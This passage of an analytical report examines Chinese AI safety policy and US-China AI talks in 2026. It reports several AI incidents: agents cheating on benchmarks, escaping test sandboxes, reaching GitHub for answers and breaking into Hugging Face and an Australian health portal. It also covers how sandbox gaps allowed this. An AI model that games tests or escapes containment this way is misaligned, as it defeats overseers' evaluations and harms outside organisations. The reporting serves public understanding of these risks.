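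CAICT followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Foreign companies' published policies were therefore influencing Chinese practice well before the incidents of 2026.

The commitments include no penalties for breaking them. They also put less weight on risk thresholds than the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which three Chinese companies signed. A threshold obliges a company to decide, before a model is finished and customers are waiting for it, what it will do if the model turns out more dangerous than expected.

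Concordia AI reported that the coding models CAICT tested eleven months later came from three of the signatories, and that most of these models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Disclosure had improved a little by then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an American campaign group's rating of leading developers, noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still found that disclosures by developers, including American companies, were inadequate and did not sufficiently address important kinds of risk.

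### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its controls before releasing the weights. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

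In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The skill itself was no accident, since Axios reports that the company had trained the model on hacking exercises to make it better at finding flaws. Z.ai's own figures show why the result worried it:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
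| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Z.ai does not mention a foreign incident in the model card, and Axios reports none among the reasons for the delay. Claude Mythos may still have influenced how Z.ai released its model, because Anthropic had also given Mythos to vetted defenders first. In July, Matt Sheehan and Kevin Xu expected the state to start a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, but a company did so first.

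The government may also have played a part. In the summer, Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. It thought the talks could change how Chinese companies release model weights. Companies in such talks have good reason to show caution before anyone orders them to.

DeepLearning.AI observes in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks also gives defenders little time to repair flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the world's computing. If the industry takes about 43 days on average to repair a high-risk flaw, as Huawei's Yang Xiaoning said, many of these flaws would still have been open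 when Z.ai released the weights.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the model card what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai lists scores on 16 benchmarks of what the model can do, but none on whether it refuses dangerous requests, deceives evaluators or stays inside a sandbox.

According to the footnotes, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, the benchmark on which OpenAI's agents had tried to cheat in July, and let it connect only to approved sites needed to install basic tools. Z.ai said this was to stop the model from cheating. The precaution was sensible, but it left the model with some connection to the internet. Restricting web access is also common in such tests, so Z.ai did not necessarily learn it from OpenAI's accident.

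### Who tested Kimi K3?

The American startup Frontier Security independently ran the test from which Kimi K3 escaped, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). Several news reports give the impression that the test took place at Britain's AI Security Institute, but Frontier had built the test environment itself, using the institute's free software, Inspect.

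The confusion probably began with reports such as Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, which said the institute had developed the testing environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) then called it a British government sandbox. The institute called Frontier's claims about its software "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the tool themselves. UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses a separate accident, which the institute detected on 28 July, in which agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

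Frontier tested Kimi K3 on defensive security work in a sandbox that blocked incoming connections but allowed some outgoing ones, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. While inspecting the sandbox, Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the solutions. OpenAI's agents had also searched for answers, but Kimi K3 found them on a public website without breaking into anything. Limiting its access to a list of approved sites, like Z.ai's, would probably have stopped it.

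A single test cannot show that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models, though Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the episode as a sign that it does. His researchers warned that other strong models with the same access would probably do the same, and two of the three Claude models in Anthropic's cases did not stop when they reached real systems.

A joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, provides better evidence on the safeguards. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first released on 23 July, the safeguards did not prevent the model from developing attacks or attempting offensive operations. The institutes had switched off the safeguards of the American models in the comparison, so the test does not show how much better the American safeguards would have done. The assessment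 still gave Moonshot a public warning four days before it planned to release the weights.

There were long reports on the attack on Hugging Face, but Chinese journalists had far less to work with on Kimi K3's escape, because Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the model. The escape also had no victim. These differences justify a shorter story, but they don't explain why Global Times, which had covered the American case at length, cited coverage of Kimi K3's escape as an example of slanted foreign reporting. Experts did discuss the model's safety. On 10 August Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, published *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion of open models and AI safety that introduces Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model.

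### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot

The paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns about "untrustworthy" agents. The Bloomberg column in The Korea Times treats this warning as a sign that Chinese companies are aware of the danger, but does not say that a foreign incident prompted it. An engineer might also call an agent untrustworthy just because it makes mistakes or follows instructions hidden in a web page, without expecting it to attack anyone.

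DeepSeek has also worked on reducing reward hacking by agents, the kind of cheating that led OpenAI's models to Hugging Face. Concordia AI covered the company's methods in mid-October. They address the cause more directly than the containment advice Chinese security specialists gave after the attack. But developers have another reason to reduce reward hacking, because an agent that cheats in training learns to pass tests instead of doing the work customers pay for.

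The same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Two weeks later, the newsletter reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Both changes followed the July attack, but each company also had reasons of its own. ByteDance took part in the reported talks with the commerce ministry, and two foreign tests of Moonshot's model had produced unflattering results. Moonshot's curbs came about three months after the joint assessment, and no change it makes now will affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

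Chinese companies do not seem to have adopted the American practice of publishing detailed accounts of their own models' escapes. In August, Z.ai opened a website for disclosing flaws that its models find, but those flaws are in other people's software. The 2024 commitments included more transparency but, at least in Concordia AI's summary, not incident reports. As long as companies report only to regulators, other developers will have to learn mainly from foreign accidents.

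### Risk indices up severalfold

Concordia AI also tests models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares Chinese and foreign models over time and gives them a Risk Index in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports results from an earlier edition. Over one year, the highest index on record had risen by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell.

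In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers have had more practice with misuse. They can train a model to refuse a request for a weapon, but this training helps less with an agent that cheats, because the request it was given is usually harmless.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The increase was much steeper than in the earlier edition, and some of it may come from changes to the tests, but the indices had already been rising for some time. The launch came two days before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so Chinese regulators and developers had a domestic warning about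 rising risks that did not depend on that disclosure.

### No recall for open weights

After the summer, both supporters and opponents of open-weight models could point to new examples. Supporters argue that security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Z.ai made this case when it announced GLM-5.3, calling for an "open shield" and offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's permission. Chinese standards envisage evaluation bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

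Critics reply that attackers can adapt an open model too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which covers an evaluation of GLM-5.2, says the model is only a few months behind the best American ones in capability but far behind in safety. It adds that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once people have the weights. If OpenAI finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers, it can change the model for all its customers or switch it off, whereas Z.ai can only publish a better version and hope that people use it. Z.ai conceded on X that it would not be able to control how people modify or use GLM-5.3.

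Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 gives the company a little influence over how others use the model. Companies that sell access to it and earn more than a certain amount must pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The review could catch a careless hosting company, but criminals who run the model themselves will ignore the licence. The hardware requirements deter more people. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop has, though a criminal group could rent a large enough server.

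Developers can therefore fix every copy of a model only before they release it, which is a good argument for delays like Z.ai's. But a delay doesn't affect models that are already out. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's gains to further training. Someone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough computing power and the right skills could in principle train it to hack better without waiting for Z.ai to release GLM-5.3.

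The case for open models is strongest where defenders need a model they can run locally, but that does not justify releasing every stronger model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read its attack logs, and GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as its successor at turning flaws into attacks. A model that writes better attacks helps defenders test their own systems, but it is not obviously better at reading logs.

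Beijing has so far accepted the risk of releasing models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptably dangerous. The article also discusses how Beijing has benefited from open models, which have put Chinese technology into products around the world. Officials seem not to have changed their minds by late August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, since Z.ai was able to publish GLM-5.3, which it had described as unexpectedly good at hacking.

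### Is Chinese AI too weak to be dangerous?

Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worry American companies, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

The British and American test of Kimi K3 partly supports him. In the institutes' 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 would probably have struggled to do what OpenAI's agents did in July.

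But the gap is a matter of months. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs, which no model had done before Claude Mythos in April. The network had no active defenders, so this does not mean that Kimi K3 could take over a well-protected company. Less than a month after the joint assessment, Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 32.2 for Kimi K3.

Xu also implies that only the most advanced models pose the risk. More capable models can do more damage, but Kimi K3 didn't need exceptional hacking skill to leave Frontier's sandbox. It used standard command-line tools and a connection that the testers had left open by mistake.

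## Did the incidents bring Beijing and Washington into talks?

Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The timing suggests that the incidents mattered, but the two governments also had other reasons to talk. Their presidents were meeting unusually often that year and needed things to agree on. Chinese models are also only months behind the best American ones, which would give Washington a reason to talk to Beijing even if no agent had ever escaped.

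### One meeting in Geneva

China and the United States agreed on an official AI dialogue after their presidents met in San Francisco in 2023, and held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that AI was a "standing item" in talks between the governments from then on. But more than two years passed before the next session.

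Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the American delegation wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing's delegation was diplomat-heavy and that the meeting had not seriously dealt with frontier risks. The newsletter reports no similar complaints from the Chinese side, but Beijing had little reason to be pleased, since the restrictions stayed and a few months later Washington held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

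In Lima that November, Xi and President Biden did agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in the dialogue, and AI talks were mostly about chips. Scholars kept meeting, and Tsinghua CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) counts 14 unofficial dialogues with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

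### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

On 24 April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. The two sides would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state groups. In early May the Wall Street Journal reported plans for recurring talks, which could also cover autonomous weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. China's foreign ministry said only that it had no information.

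Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him on human progress and better governance, with no mention of Mythos or any other incident. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

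The next step was a plan for talks, reported on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, said that officials would discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. OpenAI had discovered the attack only on 20 July, so the two governments had almost certainly planned the talks without knowing about it.

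Chinese and US officials held the AI session as part of their trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September and called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had prepared for it. Including AI in the trade negotiations gave it a regular place on a busy agenda, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the safety talks too.

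### A channel for undefined incidents

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight results of the visit. AI comes seventh, after drug enforcement and before a pair of giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The American and Chinese accounts mostly agree on what the leaders decided, but they differ in a few details:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
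| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | Meant to help de-escalate serious incidents | No purpose stated |

The name "super intelligence" comes from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, although in English the name might suggest that the talks cover only machines far more capable than people. The disagreement therefore probably has little effect on what officials can discuss.

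The White House text on the US-China channel for AI incidents leaves out important details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the text, notes that it gives no starting date and does not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to share. One investor asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

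Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future discussions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports more specific suggestions from American experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

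The attack on Hugging Face would fall short of Chan's threshold. It might not meet Triolo's either, because an American company's agents attacked a US-based platform. A better test is another OpenAI case, in which an agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. According to CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), OpenAI noticed the breach only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report through the channel for most of the summer.

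Triolo therefore says that both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. China has TC260's 2025 emergency guide, but it is voluntary and does not cover loss of control. Even with good reporting, a government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Logs of the agents' actions would help, but they could reveal how the developer's systems work. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

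It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running, and that the two sides had agreed on it in principle in May. But on 10 November Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to establish.

### What happened in November?

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

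Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States did not immediately publish its own account. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

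Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the Lima statement, which asked for human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

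A recent incident may have contributed to the agreement. On 19 September CNN reported that US forces were preparing to board a merchant ship suspected of carrying nuclear material when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that a military AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CCTV reported the incident to Chinese viewers in its programme on the September summit. The incident is a good argument for human review, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua is reported to have cited it as a reason for the agreement.

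The leaders discussed AI in November, as planned. But by early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a definition of an incident or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met privately. If they did not, the November discussion produced an oral understanding about weapons and little on the escaped agents that had made the subject urgent.

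### Shock, narrowing gap or summit calendar?

In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, Geopolitechs argued that governments tend to regulate new technologies after a shock, and that Mythos was such a shock. It compared Mythos with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which preceded the first nuclear test ban, and Chernobyl, which led to international reporting of nuclear accidents. Its more recent examples included Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and the livestreamed mosque shooting in Christchurch. In its view, the prospect of large-scale AI-driven attacks had alarmed even the American government.

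Chernobyl is the closest parallel to an AI incident bringing governments into talks, since governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the disaster. But Chernobyl had spread radiation across borders, whereas Mythos had not harmed anyone when the Treasury put AI on the agenda. A shock can also easily get credit for a policy that was already coming. In another comparison, the newsletter says the Cambridge Analytica scandal gave the European Union's data protection law enormous political momentum, but the EU had adopted that law in 2016, two years before the scandal broke.

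Geopolitechs also gives two reasons for talks that would matter little if China were ten years behind the United States in AI. If Washington made its companies submit their strongest models for review before release, Chinese companies would catch up faster unless Beijing did the same. If the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models, terrorists could look for a Chinese equivalent. The newsletter cites several estimates of the gap in spring 2026, including about seven months from the research group Epoch AI and about eight from an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

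Mythos showed what kind of model China might soon have, and the narrowing gap meant that Washington could not deal with such models alone. The gap alone does not explain why the Treasury spoke up in late April, because it had been narrowing for more than a year while the Trump administration largely ignored the dialogue.

Chinese commentators put more weight on American fear. According to Asia Times (2026), they claim that Washington wanted the September talks because China was gaining the upper hand, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. Those partnerships cannot have started the process, because the two governments had already agreed on the dialogue in May. Chan offers nearly the opposite explanation, that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. If both fear of losing the lead and confidence in keeping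 it can result in talks, we can infer little about Trump's motives from the AI gap between the two countries.

The diplomatic calendar explains much of the timing. State visits take months to prepare, so Trump would probably have gone to Beijing in May without Mythos. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that visit already announced Xi's trip to Washington in the autumn and both countries' support for the year's two multilateral summits, in Shenzhen and Miami. Leaders who meet this often need results to announce, and a dialogue with no binding commitments is easy to agree to. But the calendar doesn't explain why they chose AI. George Chen, a consultant, says agricultural trade is much easier to make progress on than AI or chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

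Mythos probably helped add AI to an existing agenda. The attack on Hugging Face came too late to start the talks, but it may have affected what they produced. The Chinese government announced only a dialogue in May, and the incident channel first appeared in its official account in September. Between those dates, an American company lost control of its agents for days without knowing it. Just before the September talks, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua cited the growing number of accidents with frontier systems to explain why two years without official talks had drawn attention (*中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, 2026). If Rudd is right that the channel goes back to May, the attack at most made it more urgent.

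### Chinese objections and American replies

Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks, calls distrust the biggest obstacle. Chinese analysts ask why they should believe that safety proposals are about mutual security when Washington treats AI as a zero-sum contest and keeps tightening chip controls. State media had made the same argument before the September summit. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The same day, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI when a reporter asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

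American experts reply that an AI disaster in the United States would quickly spread to China, so cooperation is not a concession. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. This would help technical experts make progress, but it would remove the subjects China cared about most in Geneva, and Beijing might question what it gains by taking part.

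Some Chinese experts also ask why the United States should lead on AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI. The Americans point to California's law on frontier models and to existing federal rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity. The two sides are partly discussing different problems, since China's rules mostly deal with content, registration and services for the public, while the Americans in these meetings worry about models that deceive people or act outside their control. Models from both countries escaped tests in 2026 despite the rules in place.

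Joint testing raises a more practical problem, because a thorough inspection of a frontier model requires access to its weights, code and training data. Chinese experts fear that foreign inspectors could use this access to spy on Chinese companies and perhaps on government data. Testing a model only from the outside is safer for its owner but may not be enough to verify that a promise has been kept. Some Americans suggest sharing test methods and standards, but not access to the models, starting with biosecurity or agents' permissions. Bessent's exchange of best practices fits this idea. Such an exchange would avoid the risk of spying and could improve tests in both countries, but neither side could use it to check what the other does.

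China also says that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and by September 2026 foreign reporters were calling it recently founded. A deal between the two strongest AI powers could weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. On 28 September a reporter told Guo that China had favoured a broad approach, with ethical rules and human control, while the new mechanism seemed closer to the narrower American idea of safety warnings between particular parties. According to etnet's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通* (2026), Guo did not dispute this, but repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to Washington.

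Chinese media have since presented the two approaches as compatible. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) describes the dialogue with Washington as an example that would benefit global governance. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so bilateral talks may be the only kind he will accept. A direct line would also be a faster way to warn of a runaway agent than a meeting of a large organisation.

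The final objection is that American promises may not last. Congress or a later president could undo an agreement, and some Chinese analysts fear that Washington would then use China's concessions as evidence that China had broken the rules. The Geneva dialogue lapsed after one session, which gives them some reason for doubt. The modest technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would reduce this risk, because Beijing would lose less if Washington walked away. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future anyway. The understanding on military AI is more vulnerable, because a future American president could deny that it ever existed.

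## How much of the change did the foreign incidents cause?

The talks between Washington and Beijing had several causes, and so did most of what changed inside China in 2026. The causes are easier to separate for rules than for attitudes, because rules have dates, drafts and official explanations. Showing that attitudes changed would require surveys that asked similar people the same question before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody appears to have published such surveys for China.

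### Has the Chinese public become more worried?

The closest evidence comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people in about 30 countries every year what they think of products and services that use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, reports that the share of Chinese respondents who thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025. That comparison ends before OpenClaw, Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

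When Ipsos asked again for its *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 83 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, and 79 percent said they used AI tools without always trusting them, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific economies it compared. Neither question is about loss of control, and someone can look forward to a better phone assistant and still worry about agents that break into other companies. Ipsos also surveys China online, and its samples there lean towards urban, educated and better-off people, who probably use AI more than most.

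Two published figures on Chinese optimism about AI can't be used to show a drop after July. Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, cites a Stanford figure of more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents who see AI as more beneficial than harmful. On 6 September, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gave 69 percent for those who think the benefits outweigh the risks. The text with Xinhua's video doesn't name the survey, its date or its sample, so the two figures can't be compared, despite the 16-point difference. Xinhua used the lower figure as evidence of optimism.

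Answers to these polls depend heavily on the wording. In a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, which Qian also cites, 73 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust what AI systems produce. This result and the 79 percent in the Ipsos survey could both be true despite the apparent contradiction, because people can rely on a tool at work and still check its answers.

One reason foreign accidents might not alarm people in China is that they expect their government to deal with the danger. In a survey by the consultancy Edelman, 86 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent of Americans, according to a September CNN report carried by the Bulgarian site Actualno. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that the Chinese public strongly believes the government will step in if something happens.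 People in a one-party state may answer questions about their government cautiously, so the real difference in trust could be smaller.

Qian doubts that the enthusiasm can be taken at face value. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and she argues that Chinese society learned from such upheavals that only one response to disruption was permitted. If she is right, polls about excitement could miss growing fear, and the incidents may have worried people without any survey detecting it.

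Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of mass unemployment have risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The fears also appear in policy documents. Chinese attitudes can therefore change quickly, but this change concerns people's own jobs, and it didn't take a foreign incident to cause it.

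There is even less evidence about experts, as no repeated survey of Chinese AI researchers appears to cover 2026. Duff examined 61 Chinese sources that discussed Western essays on AI risk and found that 85 percent took no position on the content. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, threads about "AI 2027", an American scenario in which AI escapes control, had almost 200,000 views, and threads about an essay by Amodei had almost 280,000. Both texts came out before Mythos, and view counts are a better measure of curiosity than of agreement.

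*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, November 2025) had already found a growing group of sceptics in Chinese media, policy and science. Some worried about safety, others about hype, jobs and wasted money. The security specialists who spoke after the July attack may have been just as worried in June, when fewer journalists were asking them. The evidence therefore does not show that the incidents changed the attitudes of either the public or experts.

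### What a clear case looks like

China has changed policy after a foreign accident before. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later, the State Council heard a report on the accident and ordered safety inspections of the country's nuclear facilities. It also told builders to stop work on any plant that did not meet safety standards, and suspended approvals of new plants until it had adopted a nuclear safety plan.

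The State Council lifted the suspension in October 2012, but it allowed no inland plants before the end of 2015 and required new reactors to meet stricter, "third-generation" safety standards. It also set a target of 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in operation by 2020. This was above the formal target of 40 gigawatts set in 2007, but below the 70 gigawatts or more that officials had been discussing before the accident.

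The decision passes all four tests of influence. It came within days of the accident, the State Council's announcement named Fukushima, and the meeting was held to respond to the accident. The decision also reversed existing policy, since China had been speeding up its nuclear programme until then. The State Council's own research office had warned against building too fast in January 2011, so the accident did not create the worry, but the warning alone had not stopped any approvals.

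AI incidents would be unlikely to meet this standard even if they alarmed officials as much as Fukushima did. Fukushima forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. The Chinese government approves every reactor, so it could stop the nuclear programme by withholding permission. No Chinese agency is known to approve individual training runs or hacking tests, so officials would first need new powers to stop them. Pausing AI development would also risk letting the United States pull ahead in a technology that Chinese leaders consider decisive, whereas pausing reactor construction carried no such risk.

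### Four documents and four tests

None of the four main Chinese documents comes close to the nuclear decision:

| Document | After a relevant incident? | Does the text describe it? | Did officials cite it? | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suspension, 2011 | Yes, by five days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules on AI companions | Yes, after the American lawsuits | One provision on suicide, later softened | No | Partly, through rules on minors and domestic cases |
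| Opinions on AI agents | After OpenClaw and Mythos, before Hugging Face | Only general similarities | No | Yes |
| Framework 3.0 | Yes | In a few passages | Only "industry reports" | Yes, but not every passage |
| Mandatory standard for agents | Unclear when planning began | No published text | Unknown | Partly, through earlier work on standards |

The July attack cannot have caused the opinions on agents, because three agencies issued them on 8 May. Mythos could have been a cause, but Anthropic had announced that model only 31 days earlier. The agencies could have added a phrase in that time, but they are unlikely to have agreed on a whole policy. OpenClaw is the most plausible foreign influence, though by May it was also a domestic problem.

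The companion rules are harder to judge because the draft matched the American cases more closely than the final text did. The drafters may have cared less about those cases than the draft suggested. Or they may have decided that companies could not find enough trained people to take over every conversation about suicide. In that case, the deaths abroad could have prompted the takeover provision, and practical objections from companies could have weakened it.

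Once the mandatory standard has a text, it will help show whether foreign incidents influenced it. If the standard covers only agents on the market, TC260's spring work on agents is enough to explain it. If it also sets isolation requirements for pre-release hacking tests, the July attack probably contributed.

### The sentence about broken isolation

TC260's example in Framework 3.0, of models that exploit a test environment to improve their scores and end up in real outside systems, has a motive, a method, an escape and a victim. Four of the cases known by September fit it to different degrees:

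- Claude Mythos broke out of its sandbox during testing, reached the internet and emailed one of Anthropic's researchers, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic disclosed the escape in April, and no outside company is known to have been broken into.
- Three other Claude models reached real systems because of a configuration error, but the published accounts do not describe them as cheating for a better score.
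- Kimi K3 looked for the answers to its test in August, but found them in public files and did not have to break into anything.
- OpenAI's agents wanted the solutions to their tasks, exploited flaws to get out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face to find them.

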